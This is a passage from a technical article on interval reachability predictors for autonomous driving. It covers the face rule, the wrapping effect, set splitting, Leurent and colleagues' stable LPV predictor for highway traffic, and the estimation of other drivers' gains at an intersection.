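The interval has widened from 2 to 2.6 m/s. Collecting the two occurrences of $v$ turns the formula into $0.7v+7.5$, which gives the exact result, $[21.5,22.9]$. This is narrower than the starting interval.

In *DEMOINTLAB*, a demonstration of his interval toolbox for Matlab, Rump gives the rule of thumb that a variable should not occur too often in a formula, but he warns of many counterexamples. Rewriting formulas by hand is also impractical for a row of cars that react to one another, so a predictor needs a more systematic method.

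### The scalar example of 2019

Leurent and colleagues demonstrate the problem in their 2019 paper with a system that has a single state variable:

$$\dot x=-\theta x+d,\qquad \theta\in[0.5,1.5],\quad d\in[-0.1,0.1],\quad x(0)\in[1.0,1.1].$$

Here $x$ could be a deviation from a target, and $d$ a small disturbance. All trajectories remain bounded, but the direct predictor's bounds diverge quickly in simulation.

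While both bounds are positive, the lower bound falls at $1.5\overline x+0.1$ and reaches zero after about 0.61 seconds. The upper bound is still at 1.01 by then. Once the bounds are on either side of zero, the equations are

$$\dot{\underline x}=-1.5\,\overline x-0.1,\qquad \dot{\overline x}=-1.5\,\underline x+0.1 .$$

Adding the equations for the two bounds shows that the midpoint of the interval decays like $e^{-1.5t}$, as it should. Subtracting them gives $\dot w=1.5w+0.2$ for the width $w$, so the width grows like $e^{1.5t}$. After 5 seconds the interval is about 830 wide.

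The bounds diverge at a rate equal to the largest permitted gain, so they diverge fastest for systems that may correct their errors most strongly. Leurent and colleagues use gains between 1 and 2 instead in their slides for the paper. The predictor is unstable for these gains too, and its width eventually grows like $e^{2t}$.

In the roundabout paper, Leurent and colleagues had already acknowledged that predictors that compute each box from the previous one may overestimate and even become unstable.

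### The face rule and the embedding system

A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. To leave through the face where the speed equals $\underline v$, a car has to be travelling at $\underline v$ at that moment. The accelerations of faster cars are irrelevant to this bound. This leads to the face rule, which goes back to a theorem that Müller published in 1927. When computing how one bound moves, hold that variable at the bound itself and let the others range over the box:

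$$\dot{\underline x}_i=\min\{f_i(z,w):\ z\in[\underline x,\overline x],\ z_i=\underline x_i,\ w\in\mathcal W\},$$

$$\dot{\overline x}_i=\max\{f_i(z,w):\ z\in[\underline x,\overline x],\ z_i=\overline x_i,\ w\in\mathcal W\}.$$

Here $w$ contains the unknown gains and disturbances.

To see why this has the inclusion property, suppose that each bound moves outward slightly faster than the rule requires. A trajectory that touches a face then immediately falls behind it and cannot cross. If $f$ has no infinitely steep changes, these bounds converge to the rule's bounds as the extra speed goes to zero, so the rule's bounds also contain the trajectory.

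The result is the embedding system, an ordinary differential equation for the lower and upper bounds of the $n$ state variables, $2n$ numbers in all. According to *immrax* (2024), a paper on a toolbox for such calculations, a single trajectory of this system replaces the infinitely many trajectories of the original one. An earlier simulator, Kay's NSIM, already replaced an imprecisely known system with a precise one of twice the order, as Puig, Stancu and Quevedo (2005) describe in *Simulation of Uncertain Dynamic Systems Described by Interval Models*. A strict guarantee still requires an error bound for the numerical solution, as with any other differential equation.

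For the speed example, the face rule gives

$$\dot{\underline v}=0.15\,(25-\underline v),\qquad \dot{\overline v}=0.45\,(25-\overline v).$$

Each bound now depends only on itself. The solutions are $25-5e^{-0.15t}$ and $25-5e^{-0.45t}$, which are the speeds of the slowest and fastest permitted drivers. After 4 seconds they are 22.3 and 24.2 m/s, which match the true band exactly. Neither bound crosses 25 m/s, so the change of sign that made the direct predictor diverge does not occur.

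In the scalar example, the face rule gives an interval from −0.16 to 0.27 after 5 seconds. The interval is exact if the gain may change over time, as Leurent and colleagues assume. Reaching the lower end requires a gain of 1.5 while $x$ is positive and 0.5 once $x$ is negative. If the gain had to stay constant, the lowest reachable value would be about −0.11.

Puig and colleagues explain that any method that computes the next set from the current one has this limitation, because at each step it combines every parameter value with every state in the set.

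### When the face rule is exact

The face rule gives the tightest possible box for order-preserving systems. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, to give the 2023 paper its title, defines the property as follows. Take two states $x\le y$ that agree in variable $i$, and two inputs $u\le v$. The system is order-preserving, or monotone, if

$$f_i(x,u)\le f_i(y,v)$$

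for every such pair and every $i$. In other words, raising one variable or input never lowers the rate of change of another variable.

In such a system, the minimum in the face rule always occurs at the lowest corner of the box, with the inputs at their lowest values. The lower bounds together follow an actual trajectory, and so do the upper bounds. A planner can therefore compute the box with two simulations, as *Efficient Reachable Sets on Lie Groups Using Lie Algebra Monotonicity* (2024) points out. *TIRA* (2019), which describes another reachability toolbox, states that the resulting interval is the only tight one.

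When a car tracks a target speed and brakes for a slower leader, raising one state variable never lowers the rate of change of another. A higher speed increases the position faster, and a faster leader never makes the follower slow down. This property fails once the driver brakes to restore the gap. A follower that is further forward is closer to its leader and brakes harder, so raising its position lowers the rate of change of its speed.

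It also fails for steering. For small deviations $y$ from the lane centre and $\psi$ from the lane's heading, the steering equations are

$$\dot y=v\,\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=-\frac{\theta_4\theta_5}{v}\,y-\theta_5\,\psi .$$

A car that is too far to the left turns to the right, so a larger $y$ lowers the rate of change of $\psi$. The face rule remains valid, but to bound the heading on one side it must use the worst-case lateral position, even though a car at that position may have a quite different heading.

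For a linear system $\dot x=Ax$ with a known matrix, one can calculate how quickly this widens the box. Under the face rule, the widths follow $\dot w=Mw$, where $M$ is $A$ with every negative entry off the diagonal made positive. The direct predictor makes the negative entries on the diagonal positive as well, and these contain the damping. With the simulator's nominal gains, the slowest-decaying or fastest-growing part of a small uncertainty changes at these rates per second:

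| Motion | True system | Face rule | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the lane centre | −2.5 | +1.3 | +6.3 |
| Restoring the gap to a known leader | −0.38 | +0.34 | +5.9 |

Suppose a car at 22 m/s is in the centre of its lane, with a heading uncertain by ±0.01 rad. Its true range of lateral positions is never wider than about 6 cm. The face rule gives a width of 0.8 m after 2 seconds. The direct predictor's interval exceeds 4 m, about the width of a lane, after only 0.7 seconds, even though the calculation assumes that the gains and the speed are known exactly. This rapid growth explains why the direct predictor's interval covered the whole road within the two-second horizon of the highway simulations.

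### The wrapping effect

The remaining growth under the face rule comes from the shape of the box. If a square rotates by 30 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is $\cos 30^\circ+\sin 30^\circ\approx 1.366$ times as wide as the square. If the program then keeps only the box, the next rotation enlarges it by the same factor. After twelve steps the square has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the box is $1.366^{12}\approx 42$ times as wide.

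Rump illustrates a single step with a box of 1 by 2 units. When the box is rotated 30 degrees, its enclosure measures 1.87 by 2.23 units, slightly more than twice the area of the original box.

Shorter steps make the wrapping effect worse. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, calculate that eight steps of 45 degrees enlarge a box 16 times in one revolution. With 360 steps of one degree, the factor is about 480. In the limit of infinitely many steps it is $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535, and the face rule gives the same factor for a continuous rotation. A planner therefore cannot remove this width by shortening its time step, although it can remove the error of an Euler step that way.

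Bounds can also grow when the system is stable. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85 per cent. The enclosing box still grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, because fitting a new box around the turned one widens it by $\sqrt2$, which outweighs the shrinking. They also show that repeated boxing adds no width when the matrices have no negative entries, which is the step-by-step version of the order-preserving case.

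Applying a fixed matrix $A$ for $n$ steps multiplies the true widths by $|A^n|$, where the bars replace each entry with its absolute value. Boxing the result after every step multiplies them by $|A|^n$ instead, so positive and negative effects from different steps can no longer cancel. In an example from Revol's *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), the long-run factor per step is 0.95 for the true system and 2.2 for the boxes. The simulated values settle near 14, but the computed interval widens from 0.1 to 117 between the first and tenth steps.

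One remedy Revol tests is to combine several steps into one matrix and compute a box only after the last step. For the rotating square, combining all twelve steps gives the identity matrix, so the box does not grow. This works when the matrix is known, but if it contains a driver's uncertain gains, the program has to bound products of interval matrices in which the same gain appears many times.

### Coordinates that move with the vehicle

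The face rule allows any coordinates, so a program can choose ones in which the set hardly turns. Jaulin (2026), in *A Müller approach for reachability*, first emphasises that the rule does not require an order-preserving system, although most earlier users applied it only to such systems. He then shows its weakness with a damped pendulum,

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-\sin x_1-x_2+u .$$

The starting angle and angular speed are uncertain by 0.01, and the input $u$ by 0.0001. The pendulum settles, but all four bounds from the face rule diverge within the six-second simulation.

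Jaulin adds what he calls a conditioner. The program computes one reference trajectory $a(t)$ from the centre of the initial box, together with a matrix $J(t)$ that describes how small deviations from this trajectory turn and stretch:

$$\dot a=f(a,\bar u),\qquad \dot J=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(a,\bar u)\,J,\qquad J(0)=I,$$

where $\bar u$ is the centre of the input interval. It then describes every possible state by

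$$e=J^{-1}(x-a)$$

and applies the face rule to $e$ instead of $x$. The matrix $J$ accounts for most of the motion, so $e$ barely changes and its box has little opportunity to grow. At any time the program can convert the result back with $x=Je+a$. This gives a tilted parallelogram in two dimensions, and an upright box around it if the planner needs one.

For the rotating square, $e$ is exactly constant and the wrapping effect disappears. The same holds for the linear steering equations with known gains and speed. In Jaulin's pendulum test, the conditioned bounds stayed stable over 20 seconds.

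The theorem behind the method applies to small uncertainties. If the initial box has a width of order $\varepsilon$ and the input intervals shrink faster than $\varepsilon$, the added width at any fixed time also shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The theorem gives no specific width for gains that vary by plus or minus 50 per cent. It also requires $f$ to be differentiable, but the driver's acceleration has a kink wherever a braking term switches on.

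Jaulin also tested a simple car model whose initial heading could be anywhere between −2 and 2 rad. The other uncertain initial values were known to within 0.001, and the noise stayed below 0.000001. He proved that the car would be in a target area after 3 seconds and avoid a forbidden area for all 4 seconds. But he had to cut the initial box into 40 pieces, with or without the conditioner, and the computation took up to 500 seconds, while a planner in traffic would need the answer in a fraction of a second.

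### Splitting the sets

Cutting a set into pieces preserves the guarantee because every true state and parameter vector starts in one of the pieces, so the union of the separate predictions contains every trajectory. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains that the smaller pieces can make interval bounds much tighter.

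In the speed example, splitting the range of gains narrows the direct predictor's band. With the full range, the band after 4 seconds is 7.9 m/s wide. Running the predictor separately for gains of 0.15 to 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.45 gives a combined band of 21.5 to 26.2 m/s, or 4.7 m/s wide. Four equal pieces reduce the width to 3.4 m/s, compared with the true width of 1.9 m/s. Splitting also limits how much the predictor lets a constant gain vary over time, because each run only allows values from its own piece.

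But the same unstable equations still govern each piece. The upper bound for the piece with the highest gains passes 25 m/s after 2.5 seconds without splitting, 3.1 seconds with two pieces and 3.8 seconds with four. From then on, the width of that piece's bounds grows like $e^{0.45t}$, as before. Doubling the number of pieces roughly halves the later width, so the bounds reach any given width only about 1.5 seconds later. This is why Leurent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the splitting in their roundabout work could "merely delay the divergence".

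Splitting does not stop wrapping either. Keeping the enclosure of the rotating square to about twice its true width after one revolution in 30-degree steps would require cutting each side into 42 parts, for a total of 1,764 pieces. Zhang and Yap ran a similar test that allowed as many boxes as needed for a fixed accuracy. With the direct method, the number of boxes kept rising, although the true square never grew. With a method by Lohner that tracks the square's orientation, 85 boxes were enough throughout. Zonotopes, which come up again in the section on platoons, also benefit from using tilted sets.

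The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities, because cutting each of $m$ quantities into $k$ parts requires $k^m$ predictions. Halving every interval produces 512 pieces for one car and $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, for ten interacting cars. Zhang and Yap derive a bound of the same form for their algorithm, in which the number of boxes grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ for an accuracy $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions.

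Adaptive methods reduce the computation by splitting only where it helps most, but the bounds for a piece that follows unstable equations will still diverge. Leurent and colleagues therefore replaced the direct predictor's equations with ones that enclose the possible dynamics in a polytope of matrices.

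## A highway predictor that stays stable

The direct predictor diverges because it bounds the whole vehicle equation with intervals, even the damping that every permitted driver provides. Leurent and colleagues (2019) split the equation into a known part, which they treat exactly, and an uncertain part, which they bound with intervals.

They start from a linear parameter-varying system,

$$\dot x=A(\theta(t))\,x+B\,d(t).$$

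With fixed parameters $\theta$, this is an ordinary linear system. Here $\theta$ is unknown and may change over time, but it stays in a known set. The disturbance $d$ has known bounds $\underline d$ and $\overline d$, and $B$ is a known matrix.

### A central matrix and its deviations

The predictor needs a central matrix $A_0$ and a finite list of deviations $\Delta A_1,\dots,\Delta A_N$ such that, for every permitted $\theta$,

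$$A(\theta)=A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i(\theta)\,\Delta A_i,\qquad \lambda_i(\theta)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i(\theta)=1 .$$

Every possible matrix is then a weighted average of the corners $A_0+\Delta A_i$, and these averages form a polytope. The centre $A_0$ must also be a Metzler matrix, meaning it has no negative entries off the diagonal, so the system $\dot x=A_0x$ is order-preserving.

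With the positive and negative parts from the roundabout predictor, applied to each entry, let $\Delta A_+=\sum_i\Delta A_i^+$ and $\Delta A_-=\sum_i\Delta A_i^-$. The new predictor is

$$\dot{\underline x}=A_0\underline x-\Delta A_+\,\underline x^- -\Delta A_-\,\overline x^+ +B^+\underline d-B^-\overline d,$$

$$\dot{\overline x}=A_0\overline x+\Delta A_+\,\overline x^+ +\Delta A_-\,\underline x^- +B^+\overline d-B^-\underline d .$$

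The term $A_0\overline x$ involves only upper bounds, so the damping in $A_0$ now limits their growth. The next two terms account for the deviations. A positive deviation raises the rate of change most when the state is as large as possible, and a negative one does so when the state is as far below zero as possible. The equation for the lower bound is symmetric.

To prove the inclusion property, consider the distance from the lower bound to the true state, $\underline e=x-\underline x$. Subtracting the equations gives

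$$\dot{\underline e}=A_0\,\underline e+\underline r,$$

$$\underline r=\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\Delta A_i\,x+\Delta A_+\underline x^-+\Delta A_-\overline x^+\Big)+\Big(Bd-B^+\underline d+B^-\overline d\Big).$$

The second bracket is nonnegative because $d$ lies within its bounds. For the first, suppose the true state is still in the box. Then $x^-\le\underline x^-$ and $x^+\le\overline x^+$, so

$$\lambda_i\Delta A_i\,x\ \ge\ -\lambda_i\big(\Delta A_i^+\,\underline x^-+\Delta A_i^-\,\overline x^+\big)\ \ge\ -\big(\Delta A_i^+\,\underline x^-+\Delta A_i^-\,\overline x^+\big).$$

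The last step uses $\lambda_i\le1$. Adding up these inequalities shows that the first bracket is nonnegative too.

For the true state to leave the box through a lower face, one component of $\underline e$ would have to reach zero and then become negative. When it is zero, the diagonal entry of $A_0$ contributes nothing, and the other entries in that row are nonnegative and multiply distances that are still nonnegative. The component therefore cannot decrease, so the state stays in the box. The same argument works for $\overline e=\overline x-x$. The argument does not require the predictor to be stable, so the inclusion property holds even if the bounds diverge.

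### The scalar example again

In the example $\dot x=-\theta x+d$, with $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1, Leurent and colleagues choose the strongest damping as the centre, $A_0=-1.5$. The deviations are then 0 and 1, so $\Delta A_+=1$ and $\Delta A_-=0$:

$$\dot{\underline x}=-1.5\,\underline x-\underline x^--0.1,\qquad \dot{\overline x}=-1.5\,\overline x+\overline x^++0.1 .$$

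The lower bound starts at 1.0 and crosses zero after about 1.85 seconds. From then on $\underline x^-=-\underline x$, and the equations become

$$\dot{\underline x}=-0.5\,\underline x-0.1,\qquad \dot{\overline x}=-0.5\,\overline x+0.1 .$$

Both rates are zero at $\underline x=-0.2$ and $\overline x=0.2$, so the interval settles at $[-0.2,0.2]$. None of this width is conservatism, because a system with a constant gain of 0.5 and a constant disturbance of 0.1 really does approach 0.2. In this example the new equations coincide with the face rule. (A remark in Leurent's thesis on the long-run behaviour has two wrong signs. With the printed signs the lower bound would settle at −0.04, and true trajectories would leave the interval.)

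With a centre of −0.45 and deviations of 0 and 0.3, the new predictor also gives exact bounds for the driver who accelerates from 20 to 25 m/s.

These results depend on the choice of centre. In the scalar example, the midpoint of the gains gives $A_0=-1$ and deviations of ±0.5. Once the bounds are on either side of zero, the width $w$ follows

$$\dot w=(A_0+\Delta A_++\Delta A_-)\,w+0.2=(-1+0.5+0.5)\,w+0.2=0.2 .$$

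The interval widens by 0.2 every second without limit, although the vehicle and the parameter set are the same as before.

### What the stability test certifies

Leurent and colleagues therefore provide a test for a given centre and list of deviations. They collect all lower and upper bounds in one vector $X$ and look for a function of the form

$$V(X)=\sum_k\Big(p_k X_k^2+z_k^+(X_k^+)^2+z_k^-(X_k^-)^2\Big).$$

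This is a weighted sum of squares in which a bound can have one weight when it is positive and another when it is negative. The sign matters because the predictor's equations change when a bound crosses zero. A set of linear matrix inequalities, a kind of condition that standard optimisation software can check, ensures that $V$ is positive and that

$$\dot V\le -X^\top\Omega X+\delta^\top\Gamma\delta,$$

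where $\Omega$ and $\Gamma$ are positive diagonal matrices and $\delta$ contains the disturbance terms. If the bounds are large compared with the disturbances, $V$ falls. Bounded disturbances then give bounded intervals, and without disturbances the intervals shrink to zero. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability.

The certificate does not establish whether the interval is narrow enough for a particular gap. It also cannot hold for the car-following model when road positions are used as variables. If both cars start 10 m further ahead at their target speed, they stay 10 m further ahead forever, so initial uncertainty about their position never disappears and no weights can satisfy the inequalities. A designer could instead test the speeds and the gap between the cars, and accept that their positions on the road become less certain as they drive.

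Knowing more about the disturbance than its size can tighten the bounds further. The paper gives an example with a known matrix and a disturbance that oscillates between −1 and 1 at 7 radians per second. If only the disturbance's size is known, the interval equations settle at about ±3.3 for the first variable. If its frequency is also known, the long-run bound is ±0.28, because the system barely responds to such fast changes. This refinement needs a constant, known matrix and applies only after the effect of the initial state has died out.

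### From the road to a linear model

To apply the predictor to traffic, Leurent and colleagues linearise the driver's steering around the lane's centre and heading. For a straight road with heading zero, this replaces $\sin\psi$ with $\psi$, $\cos\psi$ with 1, and the arcsine in the steering rule with its argument. The acceleration rule is already linear except where the two braking terms switch on, and the model sets the gain of an inactive term to zero.

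A braking term can also switch on during the prediction, so the interval for its gain has to include zero. For the gap term, for example, the interval would be 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 3. The proof allows this because the parameters may change over time.

The simulator's current code does not do this. In Farama's source file, the function that supplies the acceleration model's matrices removes the gap term unless the gap exactly equals the desired distance, which almost never happens. For the earlier driver, travelling at 24 m/s with a target speed of 26 m/s, 69 m behind a leader at 22 m/s, the permitted accelerations without the gap term range from −0.6 to 0.6 m/s². With nominal gains, the simulated driver brakes at 2.0 m/s², so bounds built on these matrices would not contain this car.

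The linear steering equations contain the speed, which is itself uncertain. Leurent and colleagues run the longitudinal predictor first, take one interval that covers all its speeds over the horizon, and treat the speed as a sixth parameter in

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot y\\ \dot\psi\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&v\\-\theta_4\theta_5/v&-\theta_5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y-y_L\\ \psi-\psi_L\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}v\,\psi_L\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

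Because $v$ appears twice, bounding each entry separately brings back the dependency effect. The product of the two off-diagonal entries determines how strongly the car returns to its lane. Its true size is $\theta_4\theta_5$, which is between 6.83 and 9.83, but if the speed is between 20 and 25 m/s and the program bounds the entries separately, the computed range is 5.5 to 12.3.

### Changing coordinates

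The steering matrix has a negative entry off the diagonal, so it is not Metzler. Leurent and colleagues choose a centre matrix with real eigenvalues and change coordinates to $z=S^{-1}(x-x_c)$, where the columns of $S$ are the eigenvectors of the centre matrix and $x_c$ is the equilibrium. In these coordinates the centre matrix is diagonal and therefore Metzler. The program predicts a box for $z$ and converts it back to road coordinates with interval arithmetic.

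Under the gain ranges documented for the simulator, no permitted driver's steering matrix has real eigenvalues, so every permitted driver slightly overshoots the lane centre. Real eigenvalues would require $\theta_5^2\ge4\,\theta_4\theta_5$, but the left side is at most 25.7 and the right side is at least 27.3. The central matrix can still have real eigenvalues because it doesn't have to belong to a permitted driver.

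A simpler change of coordinates shows how this can work. Assume a known, constant speed and $\theta_5=5$, and let $s=v\psi$ be the sideways speed and $p=\theta_4\theta_5$. Measured from the lane centre, the equations are $\dot y=s$ and $\dot s=-py-5s$. Replacing $s$ with $r=s+2.5y$ gives

$$\dot y=-2.5\,y+r,\qquad \dot r=-2.5\,r-(p-6.25)\,y .$$

The centre with $p=6.25$ is Metzler because its off-diagonal entries are 1 and 0. The only uncertain entry differs from its value in the centre by −3.58 to −0.58.

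For a box that is symmetric around zero, the half-widths $Y$ and $R$ of $y$ and $r$ follow

$$\dot Y=-2.5\,Y+R,\qquad \dot R=-2.5\,R+k\,Y,$$

where $k=0.58+3.58=4.16$ is the sum over the two corners. The slowest-decaying part of the solution changes like $e^{(-2.5+\sqrt k)t}$, or $e^{-0.46t}$, so the bounds are stable. Take the car from the previous section, in the lane centre at 22 m/s with a heading uncertain by ±0.01 rad. Its predicted lateral range is never wider than 7.5 cm and has shrunk to about 4 cm after 2 seconds. The face rule in road coordinates gave 0.8 m, even with the gains known exactly.

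Eigenvector coordinates can give much wider bounds. A centre with $p=6$ has eigenvalues −2 and −3, and the new coordinates are $z_1=3y+s$ and $z_2=-2y-s$. The uncertain term enters both equations, and the width eventually grows like $e^{6.8t}$, about as fast as with the direct predictor. The inclusion property still holds, but the bounds are useless within a second. Leurent's thesis repeats the highway example but does not list the centre used.

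Converting the box also adds width. The car's initial state is $y=0$ with $s$ between −0.22 and 0.22 m/s, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ each lie between −0.22 and 0.22. Converting back to road coordinates with $y=z_1+z_2$ gives a lateral position between −0.44 and 0.44 m, although the sensor measured it exactly. This happens because the box lets $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently, while here they always sum to zero. The added width doesn't accumulate if the program keeps predicting in $z$ and converts only its output. The coordinates $(y,r)$ keep the lateral position as a variable, so converting back doesn't widen its interval.

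Zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that can tilt, avoid this loss because a linear change of coordinates turns one zonotope exactly into another. *Safe motion planner for autonomous driving based on LPV MPC* (Carrizosa-Rendón, Puig and Nejjari, 2024) combines zonotopes with linear parameter-varying models. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates a zonotope of control actions from a vehicle's observed motion, instead of assuming bounds on the driver's gains, and then propagates it to find where the vehicle could go.

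### The highway simulations

In the highway simulations of Leurent and colleagues, the new predictor's interval for a neighbouring car stays within a narrow band over two seconds, so the ego vehicle can plan to overtake. The direct predictor's interval covered the whole road over the same period.

In another simulation, the neighbour's target lane is uncertain. Leurent and colleagues assume that drivers keep to the rightmost lane when they can. A car in the middle lane with nothing in front of it may then stay there or return to the right, but it will not move left. The prediction therefore covers the middle and right lanes and leaves the left one free. As a result, the ego vehicle overtakes only on the left, although its reward function does not penalise passing on the right. In the dense-traffic videos on the project page, the ego vehicle passes on the right only without this assumption.

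The assumption narrows the prediction by excluding some behaviour, so the guarantee no longer covers a driver who moves left for no apparent reason. This is a risk for an ego vehicle overtaking on the left.

The evidence for the highway predictor consists of figures and videos. Each figure shows the predicted interval and one true trajectory, which could reveal a violation of the bounds but gives little indication of how conservative they are. Leurent and colleagues do not report how wide the intervals are relative to the reachable set, or how often simulated cars leave them. The figures support the narrower conclusion that the direct predictor prevented an overtaking manoeuvre and the new one allowed it.

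According to the project page, the predictor also scales linearly with the size of the system and the horizon. This is plausible if the program predicts each car separately, using the interval of the car ahead as an input. A single polytope for ten cars would need a corner for each of the $2^{50}$ combinations of extreme gains.

### Enclosing the linearisation error

The inclusion proof covers the linear model, but not the bicycle model from which Leurent and colleagues derived it. Suppose a driver with nominal gains moves over by one 4 m lane at a constant 22 m/s. The heading reaches about 0.21 rad, and the car ends up about 0.3 m behind where the linear model predicts, because a car angled to the road makes less progress along it. If the car's initial position and speed are known exactly, the linear longitudinal model predicts an interval that is a single point, so this error puts the car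 outside it.

A remainder bound would repair this. The designer chooses limits for the heading and for the argument $u$ of the arcsine, computes the largest linearisation error within them, and adds it to the disturbance $d$. With $|\psi|\le0.25$ rad and $|u|\le0.31$, the errors at 22 m/s and $\theta_5=5$ are:

- between −0.68 and 0 m/s in the forward speed, from $v(\cos\psi-1)$;
- at most 0.06 m/s in the sideways speed, from $v(\sin\psi-\psi)$;
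- at most 0.026 rad/s in the turning rate, from $\theta_5(\sin^{-1}u-u)$.

The program then runs the predictor and checks that the predicted states stay within the chosen limits. If they do, the guarantee also holds for the nonlinear equations. The errors can exceed their bounds only after a trajectory crosses a limit, and it can't cross one because the predictor contains it up to that moment. If the check fails, the designer has to choose wider limits and try again.

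The added disturbance widens the bounds. Over 2 seconds, the forward error lowers the rear bound by up to 1.4 m, although the car in the example falls only 0.3 m behind. Updating the heading limit at every time step would reduce this gap, since the heading is large only briefly.

A remainder bound for these equations still does not cover the simulator's full model, in which the car moves in the direction $\psi+\beta$, as the Farama Foundation documents. At the start of the same lane change, the linear driver demands a turning rate of 1.5 rad/s. The slip angle $\beta$ then gives the car a sideways speed of about 3.8 m/s at once, whereas the linear model starts from zero. Most of this error is easy to remove. Since $v\sin\beta=l\,\dot\psi$ in that model, adding $l\,\dot\psi$ to the equation for $\dot y$ accounts for the slip and keeps the equation linear. (A turning rate of 1.5 rad/s at 22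 m/s would also require a sideways acceleration of more than 3 g, which an ordinary road car cannot reach.)

### Adding up the corners

The inclusion proof makes the bounds wider than necessary because it replaces every weight $\lambda_i$ with 1, although the weights sum to 1. Suppose an entry of the matrix depends on one of five parameters and deviates from the centre by at most $\varepsilon$. The box of parameters has $2^5=32$ corners. The entry deviates by $+\varepsilon$ in 16 of them and by $-\varepsilon$ in the other 16. The positive parts therefore sum to $16\varepsilon$, which is 16 times the largest deviation that any permitted driver can cause. The negative parts are overestimated in the same way.

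Taking the largest positive part of each entry instead of the sum preserves the guarantee, because

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta A_i^+\ \le\ \max_i\,\Delta A_i^+$$

holds for every entry whenever the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The maximum is also cheaper to compute. A program only needs the lowest and highest value of each entry of $A(\theta)$, so it doesn't have to list the corners.

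The steering example in the coordinates $(y,r)$ shows how much this can matter. The calculations in the table leave out the small range of $\theta_5$ and vary only how the program combines the corners.

| Rule for combining corners | Growth rate per second | Lateral width after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | −0.6 | 3 cm |
| Sum over 4 corners (two steering gains) | +0.4 | 16 cm |
| Sum over 32 corners (all five gains) | +5.7 | 2.2 km |

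The predictor is already unstable when the polytope has four corners, although this hardly matters over two seconds. If all five gains are put in one polytope, the sum makes the prediction useless.

The factor remains in Leurent's thesis, which builds a polytope with $2^d$ corners from $d$ parameters that the vehicle estimates from data, and still adds up the corners' positive parts. An appendix describes a polytope that fits the estimated parameter set more closely, but it has the same number of corners and is used in the same sum. Farama's code defines separate matrices for the three acceleration gains and the two steering gains. Building a separate polytope for each group would give 8 and 4 corners, reducing the factor from 16 to 4 for acceleration and 2 for steering.

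## Learning drivers' parameters at an intersection

The gain ranges in the highway predictor must cover every driver the ego vehicle might meet. After observing one driver for a few seconds, the ego vehicle can rule out gains that do not fit that driver's accelerations. *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020) uses this idea in a planner for crossing an intersection. At each time step, the planner estimates the other drivers' gains and computes a set that contains the true gains with a chosen probability. It then predicts a box for each vehicle with the highway predictor's equations and searches for the manoeuvres with the best pessimistic return.

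### From measurements to a set of gains

The method requires equations that are linear in the unknown parameters as well as in the state:

$$\dot x=A(\theta)\,x+Bu+D\omega,\qquad A(\theta)=A+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_i\,\phi_i .$$

The matrices $A$ and $\phi_i$ are known, $u$ is the control and $\omega$ is a bounded disturbance. The ego vehicle measures the state exactly and its rate of change with some noise. Subtracting all the known terms from the $n$-th measurement leaves

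$$y_n=\Phi_n\theta+\eta_n,\qquad \Phi_n=[\phi_1x_n\ \cdots\ \phi_dx_n],$$

where $\eta_n$ combines the measurement noise and the disturbance. The planner then chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\Phi_n\theta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y_n-\Phi_n\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

This is regularised least squares. The first term penalises a poor fit, with $\Sigma$ describing the size of the noise, and the second keeps the estimate moderate while there are few measurements. The solution is

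$$\theta_N=G_N^{-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n^\top\Sigma^{-1}y_n,\qquad G_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi_n+\lambda I .$$

The matrix $G_N$ grows in the directions about which the measurements contain information. Leurent and colleagues extend a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$(\theta-\theta_N)^\top G_N(\theta-\theta_N)\le\beta_N^2,\qquad \beta_N=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(G_N)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt{\lambda d}\,S ,$$

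where $S$ is a known limit on the size of each parameter. The true parameters therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, except with probability $\delta$.

The theorem assumes that the noise is independent from one measurement to the next, averages to zero, and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The inclusion property now holds only with probability $1-\delta$, and only if these assumptions are correct.

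The underlying theorem covers all time steps at once, so frequent replanning does not add to the risk, but estimating more drivers does. If the planner estimates ten drivers separately with $\delta=0.05$, the chance that at least one set misses the true gains can be as high as 50 per cent. Setting $\delta=0.005$ for each driver reduces that chance to at most 5 per cent.

### One driver's gain

Take the driver who is travelling at 20 m/s, wants to reach 25 m/s, and has a gain between 0.15 and 0.45. Writing the gain as $0.3+\vartheta$ gives a single unknown with $|\vartheta|\le0.15$. Suppose the ego vehicle measures the acceleration with a standard error of 0.5 m/s², always when the car is 5 m/s below its target speed. Each measurement then adds $5^2/0.5^2=100$ to $G_N$. With $\lambda=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the half-width of the interval for the gain is

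$$\frac{\beta_N}{\sqrt{G_N}}=\frac{\sqrt{\ln(N+1)+2\ln20}+1.5}{10\sqrt{N+1}} .$$

The table assumes that the estimate comes out at 0.3 each time. The predictions start at 20 m/s and look 4 seconds ahead.

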